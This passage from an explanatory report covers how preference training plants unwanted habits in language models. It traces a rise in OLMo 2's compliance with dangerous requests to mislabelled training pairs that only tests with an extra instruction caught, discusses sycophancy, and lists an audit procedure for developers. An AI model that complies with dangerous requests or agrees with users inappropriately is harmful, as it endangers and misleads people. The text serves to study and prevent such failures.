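In the closest known case from a released model trained with DPO, the model became more likely to comply with dangerous requests when a harmless extra instruction was attached. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO on 120 such prompts. The model almost never complied before DPO, but complied in 7.63% of samples afterwards. It still refused nearly all the same requests when they came without the extra instruction, so a safety test that used only plain requests would have missed the change.

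To find the cause, they compared the model's internal activations on the chosen and rejected outputs of each training pair. They ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely the difference in activations matched the difference between complying and refusing. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen output complied with a dangerous request and the rejected one refused. The outputs came from 20 models, and GPT-4o had graded them.

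Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model on altered data. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs cut the compliance rate to 2.86%, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.67%. Swapping the labels on the top-ranked pairs cut the rate to 1.66%, but made the model somewhat worse at mathematics. Dropping every pair from the four source models that contributed most to the problem cut the rate furthest, to 1.17%. Because they retrained with a random control, their evidence about the cause is much stronger than what OpenAI could offer for its feedback loop.

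Wrong labels explain most of the rise in OLMo 2, so it is not a case of displacement. A limited search found no public incident traced to displacement or gradient entanglement. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because tracing one requires the training pairs and the model from before and after preference training, which few developers release. Developers may also catch such failures before launch or attribute them to something else.

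### Auditing for unwanted habits

The cases suggest a procedure for a developer who suspects a habit, or wants to find one early.

1. Track how often the trait appears in each product setting. A random sample of 10,000 ChatGPT responses would have included only about 250 from Nerdy, so sample each setting separately. Wu and colleagues recommend counting both how often a pattern occurs and how often it is out of place. The second count matters for words like "frog", since OpenAI found that most of its uses were legitimate.
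2. Compare reward scores for outputs with and without the trait, always on the same prompt. Do this for each reward separately and for the weighted total, because the total is what training follows. Look at the highest scores as well as the average.
3. Test for the trait outside the condition that training rewarded. If it grows by the same factor with and without the personality prompt, removing the prompt won't remove the habit. Include the context that real users bring. In tests of 14 models by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a short profile of the user placed before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.
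4. Check model outputs before reusing them as training data. Count the trait in the new data and in the data for the previous model, and search for related traits, as OpenAI did when it found raccoons and pigeons. For preference pairs, also look for labels that reward the wrong output. If removing the suspect examples is expensive, test it on a small model first, with random removal as the control.

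Comparisons with a base model, which has had no fine-tuning, can mislead because base models often write text that doesn't answer the question. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of three training pipelines and found that only 15–48% of the base models' responses were both coherent and responsive. A habit can seem to appear during preference training because the earlier model rarely gave a proper answer that could show it.
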